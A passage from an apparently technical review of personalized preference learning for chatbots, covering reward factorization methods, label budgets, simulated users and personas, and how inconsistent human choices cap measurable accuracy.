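The gains on real people are small and depend heavily on who runs the test. Lee and colleagues reran several of the older methods, as did Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *PerSPL*. The table gives accuracy on new users in tests with real people, including Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. On Reddit, each training user supplied 100 labels.

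| Test | Shared model | Variational preference learning | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 62.1% | 66.2% |
| Reddit, Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| Reddit, Xu and colleagues | 64.3% | 56.9% | 68.4% |
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues | 78.1% | 61.9% | 78.4% |

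LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared in the rerun, possibly because the underlying models differed. Bose and colleagues used the frozen internal representations of an existing reward model, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained a small language model throughout. On Reddit, LoRe had an advantage of two to six points in all three tests. Variational preference learning mostly did worse than no personalization, but Xu and colleagues ran it on GPT-2, as its released code does, which put it at a disadvantage.

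The choice of shared model also matters. On Reddit, a general-purpose reward model that Xu and colleagues had not trained on the users' labels scored 64.6%, slightly more than their own pooled model. On HelpSteer2, where simulated users weight human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity, LoRe beat the pooled model by 6.9 points but the general-purpose model by only 2.7. In all three papers, the authors' own method came first.

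### People whom the components do not fit

All the factorization methods assume that a new person's preferences are some mixture of the shared components. If they are not, more labels will not fix the problem. Suppose Ben also likes answers that draw on his faith, with a weight of 2, and no component measures this. Given two answers that differ by 1 on this trait and are otherwise equal, he picks the religious one 88% of the time. The model gives both answers the same score and predicts 50%, however many labels he has supplied. The missing component can also distort his other weights. If the religious answers Ben chose were also the friendlier ones, his friendliness weight will rise, and the system will offer him friendly secular answers that he doesn't particularly want.

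LoRe also requires that its weights not be negative and that they sum to 1. Every person's score is then a weighted average of the component scores, so if all the components favour A over B, the model must predict that everyone prefers A. Xu and colleagues use the same kind of weights with only two components in their Reddit and Chatbot Arena models, which therefore represent each person's preferences as a single number, the person's position between two reward functions.

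The clearest evidence on components comes from *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025). They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable traits, such as an answer's length or its number of adverbs. They learned one set of components from labels that identified the user and another from pooled labels, then fitted weights for 500 new users from ten labels each. The first set predicted about 70% of the new users' choices. With the same ten labels per user, the second set did no better than a model with no personalization, evidently because pooled training had not captured the traits on which these users differed.

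A second experiment came closer to testing a user unlike those in training. Barreto and colleagues treated 8 or 10 existing reward models as users, trained on all but one, and adapted to the one left out with 50 labels. Their method matched or beat the shared model in most cases. However, the reward models had all learned from human preferences, and each reflected an average over many people, so the one left out was probably less unusual than some individuals.

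The simulated users in PersonalLLM and HelpSteer2 are a poor test of the assumption that a person's preferences are a weighted sum of components, because their preferences were constructed that way. This may partly explain why gains are larger on simulated users than on real people, though inconsistent answers and broad agreement among real people would also produce this gap. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how many people the components fit poorly, since a few badly served users barely change it.

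### How many people and how many labels

Covering more kinds of people requires more people in the training data, and Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that shows how much this matters. Suppose that m people supply n labels each, and scale the prediction loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any one model chosen in advance, the gap between its average loss on these labels and its true average loss over the population is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

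(1/3m) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V₁ is the variance of the loss within a person, averaged over people, and V₂ is the variance of people's average losses. Collecting more labels per person shrinks only the V₁ term, while adding people shrinks the whole bound, roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of people.

With V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for example, ten labels from each of 100 people give a bound of 0.047. Unlimited labels from those people would only reduce it to 0.042. One label from each of 1,000 people reduces it to 0.020. For a fixed number of labels, the bound is smallest when each label comes from a different person.

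A developer cannot follow this advice literally. Barreto and colleagues apply the result to a system that adapts to each user by having every person supply extra labels to fit that person's weights. The bound also widens as training chooses among more candidate models, but only with the logarithm of their number. In practice, once each person has given enough labels to show what they like, the next label should usually come from somebody new.

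Shenfeld and colleagues cite a bound on the error in the weights fitted to the new user's labels. The bound grows roughly in proportion to the number of components. If the labels cover all the components evenly, it also shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so doubling the components could require about four times as many labels to keep the bound the same in the worst case. They choose questions using a looser bound, which grows exponentially with the number of components. Neither bound explains why 10 or 20 labels work in practice, and the evidence for those numbers is experimental.

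### Asking better questions

A system can also learn more from each label by choosing what to ask, which is called active learning. Shenfeld and colleagues extend the earlier calculation from one trait to several by keeping a running total of the information that a person's choices have supplied about each combination of components. They then generate two answers that differ strongly along the combination with the least information. If Ben had already compared answers that differed in brevity and technical detail, his next pair would differ in friendliness.

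In their test on PRISM prompts with simulated labels, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. At 50 cents a label, that would reduce the cost per person from over $20 to $7.50. Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions well halved the number needed in simulated control tasks, such as one where an agent had to work out which place in a maze the user wanted it to reach. They did not test this on language models.

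Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, studied the same problem for a single shared ranking of 100 simulated items. Their best method, which pairs the items whose comparison is hardest to predict, needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 to do better. The pairing rule would have to change for personalization, because a choice between nearly identical answers is hard to predict but reveals almost nothing about the person's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' method avoids this problem by also considering how different the answers are.

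The alternative is to ask people to describe what they want. Shenfeld and colleagues tried this by giving the model the instructions PRISM's participants wrote. The resulting answers beat non-personalized ones 61.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for factorization after five comparisons and 80.2% after ten. This test probably favours factorization, because a language model imitated the participants both when supplying comparisons and when judging the answers, whereas the instructions came from the participants themselves.

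A language model can also read a person's past choices directly. Barreto and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten labelled examples from each simulated user, and both predicted further choices no better than chance. But the users' preferences were about adverb counts, and such preferences are unusually hard to guess from examples. Both models are also now several generations old.

### Using answers that nobody has labelled

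PerSPL, a method from Xu and colleagues, uses semi-supervised learning to make up for the scarcity of labels. It trains a reward model on a person's few labels, uses that model to predict how the person would judge many unlabelled answers, which are easy to generate, and then trains on the confident predictions.

The difficulty is that an unlabelled answer comes alone, while the Bradley-Terry model fixes only the difference between two answers' scores. Suppose that a preferred and a rejected answer score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. Both comparisons come out right, but the rejected answer to the first prompt scores far above the preferred answer to the second. No single threshold could separate good answers from bad ones. PerSPL adds a penalty that pulls the average score of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. It then works as follows:

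1. Train the personal reward model on the labelled pairs, with the penalty.
2. For each person, estimate from the labelled pairs how likely an answer with a given score is to be one that the person would choose.
3. Label the unlabelled answers for which this probability is very high or very low, and ignore the rest.
4. Train a fresh model on the real and the guessed labels together, and repeat.

On Reddit, with 20 new annotators who each supplied 50 labels, PerSPL reached 70.1%, compared with 64.3% for the shared model. On Chatbot Arena, with 19 new users who each supplied 12 labels, it reached 81.0%, compared with 78.1%. Both groups were real people, but the second was small and the results varied by two or three points between runs.

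The unlabelled answers contributed little of this. When Xu and colleagues removed only those answers, accuracy on new users fell by 0 to 0.6 points across four settings on Reddit and HelpSteer2, and accuracy on people in the training data fell by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Without the centring penalty, the guessed labels made the model worse. The small gains are unsurprising because the guesses come from the person's existing labels. They can help the model apply what it has learned more consistently, but they cannot reveal a preference that the person's choices never showed.

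### Collecting labels from ordinary use

New information has to come from the person, and the least demanding way to get it is to ask during normal use. ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers to their question and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that users are the best judges of answers to their own prompts but have no particular reason to choose carefully. Developers also can't plant test questions in a user's conversation to check for carelessness, as they can with paid annotators.

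Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a person with attentiveness η, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive person picks the stronger model 80% of the time (μ = 0.8), a person with attentiveness η = 0.2 picks it 56% of the time. An algorithm estimates each person's attentiveness from their choices, and the developer discards the labels from the least attentive people.

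In a test on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each, the filter kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. A model trained on their labels beat the original model 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 58% to 67% for one trained on all the labels. The filter had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because careful and careless users then chose each model equally often.

Fifty labels per person would be plenty for the factorization methods, but Cai and Li pool the labels to train one model for everyone. Their filter is also poorly suited to personalization, because it assumes that attentive people all prefer the stronger model's answers equally often. Someone who consistently prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, would look completely inattentive, and the filter would discard the labels that show how this person differs from the majority.

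## Simulated users as a substitute for people

Researchers tested many of the previous section's methods on simulated users, which are programs that give preferences in place of a person. Simulated users make preference data cheap and let a team repeat an experiment exactly. How well the results carry over to people depends largely on where the simulated preferences come from.

### Four ways to make preferences

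The simplest technique is persona prompting, in which a researcher describes a person to a language model and asks it to choose as that person would. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used six one-line preferences in three opposed pairs: answers for a schoolchild or for a PhD student, concise or exhaustive, friendly or unfriendly. Choosing one preference from each pair gives eight kinds of user. For 10,000 prompts, a language model wrote pairs of answers aimed at one of these preferences, and GPT-4 picked the answer that better fit that preference.

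"Personalized Soups" trained a separate model for each of six preferences, which form three opposed pairs. For a user who wants simple, concise and friendly answers, it averaged the parameters of the three matching models. Six training runs therefore cover eight kinds of user, and with ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024.

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, wrote much fuller descriptions and generated the data as follows:

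1. Draw demographic details from the US Census Bureau's records of individual survey respondents, and discard combinations that GPT-4 finds inconsistent.
2. Add personality scores, values and quirks, and have GPT-4 write details such as the person's lifestyle.
3. Take a controversial question from PRISM and have GPT-4 answer it without seeing the persona.
4. Have GPT-4 rewrite the answer to reflect the persona's values.
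5. Record the rewritten answer as the one the persona prefers.

The last step assumes, without checking, that the persona prefers the rewritten answer. When a model playing the persona chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. The dataset has 1,586 personas, 3,868 questions and 317,200 pairs, or 200 pairs per persona.

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, built simulated users from ten existing reward models instead of descriptions. They collected 10,402 open-ended prompts, had eight leading language models of the time answer each one, and scored every answer with every reward model. Each user is a set of ten weights that sum to 1, and the user's score for an answer is the weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores. Reward factorization also uses a weighted sum, but its components are learned. The weights are drawn at random, and a setting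 called α controls how much users differ. When α is very low, each user nearly copies one reward model, and when it is high, users are much alike. Once the roughly 832,000 scores exist, creating another user takes almost no further computation.

Li and colleagues inferred the preferences in the AlignX dataset mainly from Reddit replies. A language model rates each reply to a post on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness. A program then groups similar replies, takes two from different groups and labels one as preferred. It records a positive preference for each dimension on which the preferred reply rates higher than the other, and a negative preference for each on which it rates lower. Sixteen similarly rated replies to other posts can then serve as the history of a composite user.

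In one example, a parent asks for advice about a daughter with learning difficulties. The dataset lists the user as preferring a curt reply about "expecting miracles from strangers on the internet" to a warm and practical one. The program inferred this preference from the user's supposed history, which includes a sarcastic comment about potty training. But a person who writes sarcastic comments may well still want kind advice.

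*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) simulates whole conversations, so that preferences emerge in response to answers. Its generator, PersonaGym, produced the public dataset PersonaAtlas. The generator picks a persona, hides some of its traits at random and turns the rest into instructions for a language model that plays the user. About half the time, this model rewords the opening request in the persona's style. A second model answers, the first reacts, and a third adds noise such as spelling mistakes. The program labels a turn a failure if the simulated user then asks for a change, and a success if the conversation ends without a follow-up. This rule works in the simulation because the simulated user stops only when it is satisfied, but real people also stop when they give up.

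### The case for simulation

Castricato and colleagues argue that human datasets such as PRISM don't let researchers test new models on the people who supplied the original preferences. A simulated persona remains available to judge any new answer. Collecting 317,200 human labels would also cost about $159,000 at the 50 cents per label assumed earlier, and a team would have to pay again to test a new model's answers.

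Ma and colleagues point out that simulation also avoids the privacy problems of releasing real conversations. *DeepPersona* (2025) presents its generated profiles, which have hundreds of attributes, as a way to test alignment without sensitive user data.

Researchers also know a simulated user's true preferences. With real people, they see only choices, but in PersonalLLM they know the exact weights that define each user's preferences. They can therefore check whether a method has learned the right preferences or has only predicted some choices correctly.

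Zollo and colleagues don't claim that PersonalLLM's simulated users are realistic. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that computer vision researchers used for years to test their methods. Distinguishing 120 breeds of dog is not a realistic task, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better in real applications. By the same reasoning, simulated users need only be good enough to show which personalization methods work better.

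### How simulated users behave in conversation

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real ChatGPT users. The researchers extracted the user's goal from each of 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, then had every simulator pursue the same goals in conversations with an assistant. A language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

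The main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulators differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing. The writing figure may understate the gap, because that simulator was trained on conversations from the same collection. The next closest simulator scored 0.466. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users, but it produced too few terse messages and blunt instructions, and too many greetings and thanks.

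Many simulators also resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so agreement among several of them is weak evidence that a result holds for real users. Combining simulators helped only a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the coding gap from 0.246 to 0.226.

Part of the problem is that most simulators are chat models trained to be helpful assistants. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to write the user's side of a conversation. Training used 343,951 real conversations and took 227 hours on four graphics processors. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant said it didn't know the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer the question itself 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8b.

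The choice of simulator can change a benchmark result considerably. On 65 coding and maths tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they did not have people do the tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also often added demands missing from the original tasks, which may have made the tasks harder.

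*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI agent handling the requests. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. Simulators made the agent's work easier by giving more information upfront and complaining less. As a simulator, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people.

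Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, although it had been among the closest to real users in Mehri and colleagues' test. It apparently had trouble following the detailed instructions for each role, so a simulator that is realistic in open conversation may be a poor choice for a structured task. When the team gave GPT-5-mini instructions based on how people had behaved, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks, so prompting was not an easy solution either.

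The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, and compared how often the agent succeeded with them and with simulated users at each level of difficulty. The average gap was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English (SAE) and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among participants aged 18 to 34, it was 13.0 points for SAE speakers and 18.9 for both AAVE speakers and Indian participants. Some of the gap arises because the team chose tasks by their success rate in only five simulated runs, but this affects all groups alike and cannot explain the differences between them.

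### Whether personas share people's preferences

A simulated user could write unlike a person and still prefer the same answers, so studies of conversation are only indirect evidence about preferences. Castricato and colleagues tested preferences more directly by asking 80 people to imitate 20 of their personas. Agreement between these people and GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This shows that GPT-4 interprets a written persona much as people do, but because the participants were not speaking for themselves, it doesn't show that a real person who fits the description would make the same choices.

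In PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with Americans who had answered opinion polls. They scored the similarity between the two distributions of answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The simulated users scored 0.839, higher than any language model in an earlier study, but the margin was small for the groups reported in detail. For people earning less than $30,000, the simulated users scored 0.838 and ada, a small early OpenAI model, scored 0.833. The test also compares whole populations, so the simulated users could match the polls perfectly without any of them resembling a real person.

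Studies disagree on whether adding detail to personas makes them more accurate. *DeepPersona* reports that it improved the accuracy of simulated surveys, but *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In its marketing tests, age and gender alone predicted responses with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a model and 50.7% for profiles defined by experts. Adding traits such as education and decision style to personas that gave only age and gender also made their internal representations more alike in one large model, where the average distance between them fell from 14.4 to less than 6.

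The team also checked whether demographic groups that disagree in real life still disagreed when a model played them. The correlations between real and simulated disagreement were weak or negative across political opinions, moral dilemmas and judgements of websites, where GPT-4o's was −0.37. A model that reproduced the real differences would show a strongly positive correlation. This is stronger evidence against the personas than the shrinking distances, which measure what happens inside a model rather than its choices.

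These tests concern groups, but personalized alignment needs to predict individuals. *The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) used over 110,000 choices by 1,000 real Facebook users. GPT-4o chose between two pages that a person followed, sometimes after receiving the person's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line summary of their tastes. The paper reports that letting such a model choose for people makes their choices less distinctive and less diverse. Neither choice was wrong, since the person followed both pages, but a simulator that favours the more conventional option will understate how much people differ.

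### Whether imperfect users can rank methods

Jang and colleagues' experiment allows a direct test of the ranking argument, because GPT-4 and 24 crowdworkers compared the same six methods. Both judged answers against assigned preferences, so the human results don't show what the crowdworkers themselves liked. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | People as judges |
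|---|---|---|
| Averaging the parameters of separate models | 55.2% | 55.3% |
| Training one model to imitate preferred answers | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with all preferences in the prompt | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Stating preferences in the prompt, without training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| The original model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

GPT-4 and the crowdworkers agreed on the top three methods and on the order of 11 of the 15 possible pairs, but they disagreed about which method was best. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred parameter averaging to reinforcement learning with prompts 53% of the time, while the crowdworkers preferred it 44% of the time. They also disagreed about whether stating preferences in a prompt beats ordinary RLHF, with GPT-4 favouring the prompt 62% of the time and the crowdworkers 47%.

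Variational preference learning, discussed in the previous section, easily beat a shared model on its developers' simulated users but mostly lost to one in later tests with real people. Even allowing for the old language model used in some of those tests, the simulated result was a poor guide to how the method would rank on human data.

### Two built-in distortions

Simulated users are usually far more consistent than people. A PersonalLLM user always picks the answer with the higher score, and a persona in PERSONA always prefers the rewritten answer, whereas real people often choose differently when asked again. This makes simulated users unrealistically easy to learn from. Suppose a user's trade-off between brevity and detail is a number between 0 and 1, and a researcher can choose which answers to compare. Each choice by a perfectly consistent user can halve the range of possible values,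 so ten choices can narrow it to about a thousandth. In the earlier example, a rough estimate of one weight took 45 choices from a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model.

Designers can add noise to simulated users, as Ma and colleagues do, but they have to decide what kind. Spelling mistakes and randomly reversed labels don't reproduce how people hesitate between similar answers or change their minds.

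The second distortion is that simulated users disagree only in ways the designer has allowed. Jang and colleagues' users can differ over friendliness but not religion. If all ten reward models in PersonalLLM prefer the same answer, every possible user does too. The designer also controls how much users disagree. Zollo and colleagues found that a majority of their users preferred the same answer for only about half of the prompts, compared with nearly 90% when they gave personas to a single reward model. They present this as an advantage over persona prompting, but more disagreement is not necessarily more realistic, and changing α would change the figure. The gain from personalization on such data therefore depends partly on a setting the researchers chose.

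The choice of traits also affects whom a simulation represents. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas. Of these, 43% aimed to represent a general population without specifying it further, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. Gender appeared in 25 of the studies and age in 19, but disability in only five. The review proposes a checklist for researchers to report the task, the target population and the source of the persona data.

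### Where the substitution holds

Simulated users work well for questions about a method itself, such as whether it recovers preferences that are known to exist, how many labels it needs under ideal conditions, and how well it performs when a quarter of the labels are wrong. They are also useful for finding faults cheaply. If a method cannot learn a simple, consistent preference from a simulated user, there is little reason to expect it to learn a real person's preferences from noisier choices. Naous and colleagues similarly recommend simulation for finding flaws that affect many users, and research with real people for understanding particular groups.

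Simulated users are a poor substitute for people in determining how much people will benefit, which of two similar methods they will prefer, or whether a system serves a minority well. They also can't solve the cold start problem on their own. Simulating many users may help a model learn how preferences tend to vary, but the model still needs evidence from a new user to infer which of those preferences that person has.

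Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks and reporting whether the ranking stays the same. For personalized answers, having 100 people make 15 comparisons each would cost about $750 at 50 cents a comparison. Unlike participants in several of the studies above, these people would need to judge answers to their own questions by their own preferences.

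## Inconsistent answers, small samples and the limits they set on any score

Researchers test a personalized model by comparing its predictions with a real person's choices, but people sometimes choose differently when they see the same two answers again. Each person also provides only a few choices. Both problems limit what anyone can conclude from a score such as 70% accuracy.

### How often people repeat their choices

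*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about people, directly tested the consistency of participants' preferences. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, a test-retest agreement of 68%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

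Agreement was 73.9% (34 of 46) where the participant had first called one answer "much better", and 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it "slightly better". This fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts less consistent choices between answers with similar scores. But the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance.

Studies rarely report how often annotators agree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that did. Over half of these concerned machine translation. For example, *Re-assessing the WMT2013 Human Evaluation with Professional Translators Trainees* (Vela and van Genabith, 2015) asked translation students to rank five translations of each of 200 sentences, 20 of which appeared twice. In the pilot study, evaluators gave the same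 verdict on 80% of the repeated pairs on average, but individuals ranged from 52% to 100%.

Questions of taste give similar figures. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled phrases in research papers, including whether the wording was annoying. When shown some phrases again without warning, one annotator gave the same label for 61 of 80 (76%) and the other for 67 of 80 (84%). People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they say which they like. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators' ratings of how similar two answers were stayed highly stable when they repeated the task after a substantial delay, with the order reversed.

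In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in PRISM where participants had happened to score nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant said "Hello" to a model on three occasions and scored the same friendly reply 10, 50 and 100. A shift in scores is weaker evidence of inconsistency than a reversed choice, since the person may still prefer the same reply. PRISM's participants also scored opening replies side by side, so a reply could score lower because the others were better.

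Inconsistent people can still have distinctive preferences. In Vela and van Genabith's main study, evaluators agreed with themselves at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 and with each other at 0.51. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that, in one labelling project, stable differences between annotators contributed more to disagreement than ambiguous items did. Most personal datasets don't allow such comparisons. The Reddit summary data have no repeated labels, so Dong and colleagues could not measure people's consistency and guessed that it is at most about 0.9.

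### The accuracy ceiling

Test-retest agreement can be turned into a limit on accuracy. Suppose that a person has a stable preference for each pair of answers, and that each choice matches it with probability p, independently of the other choice. The two choices agree if both match the preference or neither does, so the agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

For a = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and p is 0.8. A model that correctly predicted all of the person's stable preferences would match 80% of their recorded choices. The other 20% are slips, which it could not predict, so no model's expected score can exceed about 80%. The same formula gives a ceiling of 85% for the strong preferences and 71% for the slight ones.

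The highest accuracy a model can reach is above the rate at which first and second choices agree, because the second choice contains slips too, while a perfect model makes none. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the agreement rate of 73.9%, but the model is still about 12 points below a ceiling of 85%.

The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair. In practice some choices are easy and others close to a coin toss, which lowers the ceiling. To see why, let each pair i have its own probability pᵢ, and let qᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfectly stable choice. Then:

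- the expected agreement on the pair is (1 + qᵢ²) / 2
- the best possible accuracy on the pair is (1 + qᵢ) / 2

An agreement rate of 68% means that qᵢ² averages 0.36. The variance of qᵢ, which is the average of qᵢ² minus the square of the average qᵢ, cannot be negative, so the average qᵢ is at most √0.36 = 0.6. The ceiling is therefore at most 80%.

The ceiling is also at least 68%. Since qᵢ lies between 0 and 1, it is never smaller than its square, so its average is at least 0.36. The ceiling would be exactly 68% if answers were perfectly stable on 36% of the pairs and coin tosses on the other 64%. In that case, the reward model's 72.8% on strong preferences would be close to the limit for those pairs, 73.9%. Telling these cases apart would take more than two judgements of each pair.

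The small sample adds uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 78%, which corresponds to upper bounds on accuracy between 69% and 87%. This range is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the 75 choices were independent when they came from only ten people. One unusually fickle person would affect several choices.

If the independence assumption fails, the estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. It would be too high if participants remembered their first choice and repeated it, or if they habitually favoured the answer on the left and the order stayed the same. A model could learn to predict that habit and score better without learning which answer the person likes. The ceiling could be too low because moving to "about the same" on the scale counted as a change. If half of the 24 changes were moves to that option, agreement among the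 remaining pairs would be 81% and the ceiling 89%.

People also give the same film different ratings at different times, and recommender-system researchers call the limit this sets on any score the magic barrier. *The Magic Barrier Revisited* (2017) argues that the position of the barrier is uncertain, and that good systems close to it become impossible to tell apart.

When many people judge the same items, researchers can estimate a ceiling on any score without asking anyone the same question twice. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) did this for judgements about pairs of sentences, by predicting each of ten people's choices from the majority vote of the other nine. This method does not suit personalization because it treats a person's unusual tastes as noise.

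Slips also shrink the differences between models. If a model is right about a share c of the person's stable preferences, its measured accuracy is

c × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

With p = 0.8, a model that gets 90% of the preferences right scores 74%, and one that gets 80% right scores 68%, so a real gap of ten points appears as six. A model that scores 70% gets 83% of the preferences right.

Inconsistent answers make it misleading to compare scores between people. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of both Ana's and Ben's preferences, but Ana's choices match her preferences 95% of the time and Ben's match his only 70% of the time. Measured against their choices, the model scores 86% for Ana and 66% for Ben, although it has learned their preferences equally well.

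### Ten comparisons are too few

Even for a consistent person, a short test gives an unreliable score. If a model's true accuracy is 70% and the test has n held-out comparisons, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). With ten comparisons, the standard error is about 14 percentage points, and the model will score 50% or less in 15% of tests and 90% or more in another 15%. With 100 comparisons, more than most people will provide, the standard error is still 4.6 points.

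Comparing two models is harder. Suppose that one is right 70% of the time and the other 75%, and that a researcher tests each on a separate sample of comparisons from the same person. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The two samples together would cost $1,250 at 50 cents a comparison, and the median annotator in Community Alignment provided only 67.

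Testing both models on the same comparisons considerably reduces the number needed, because only the cases where the models disagree matter. If only the better model is right in 10% of cases and only the worse model is right in 5%, about 470 comparisons are enough. That is still far too many for one person, but roughly 50 people could supply them by making ten each.

Most studies therefore average over users. If 100 people each label ten test pairs and the model is 70% accurate for all of them, the standard error of the average is 1.4 points. If the model's true accuracy instead varies between people with a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error rises only to 1.7 points.

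Averaging works even better for questions about a whole population. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability of the overall results was about 0.97. This figure doesn't measure how consistent any one person was, and the paper warns that it is not a ceiling on human performance.

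An average can hide what happens to individuals. A five-point gain could mean that everyone gained five points, or that three-quarters of users gained ten while the rest lost ten. Individual scores are unreliable when the tests are short. If the model is 70% accurate for each of 100 people and is tested on ten questions per person, it will score 40% or lower for about five of them by chance. A reader could easily mistake those five for a minority that the model serves badly. Scores for larger groups, chosen before looking at the results, give more reliable evidence about who loses.

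### Testing uses up the labels

Suppose a person is willing to make 20 comparisons. Training on ten and testing on the other ten leaves a standard error of about 14 percentage points in the measured accuracy. Training on 15 gives a better model, but testing on only five raises the standard error to about 20 points.

Cross-validation reduces the conflict between training and testing by rotating which comparisons are held out, so that each one is used for both. But it adds no new data, so 20 comparisons still leave an error of about ten points. The score also describes several slightly different models rather than the final one.

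Testing whether a personal model works can cost more than training it. Measuring an accuracy of 70% with a standard error of five percentage points takes 84 comparisons, or $42, while the earlier rough estimate of one of a person's weights took 45 comparisons in the best case.

Repeating questions uses money that could pay for new ones. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a personalization benchmark for robots, asks every participant to judge the same 20 scenarios twice to measure consistency. If a person choosing between two answers makes the same choice both times in 68% of cases, an estimate of that rate from 20 repeats would still have a standard error of about ten percentage points. A developer can get a usable estimate for less money by collecting a few repeats from each of many people, but that gives a ceiling on scores for the group, not for each person.

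The benchmark then gives more weight to consistent participants, which can change whose preferences count. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful requests are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Some of this may be an artefact of the scale, because anyone who rates nearly everything close to 100 appears consistent, but either way the remaining annotators no longer represent the original group.

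### Individual rankings of chatbots

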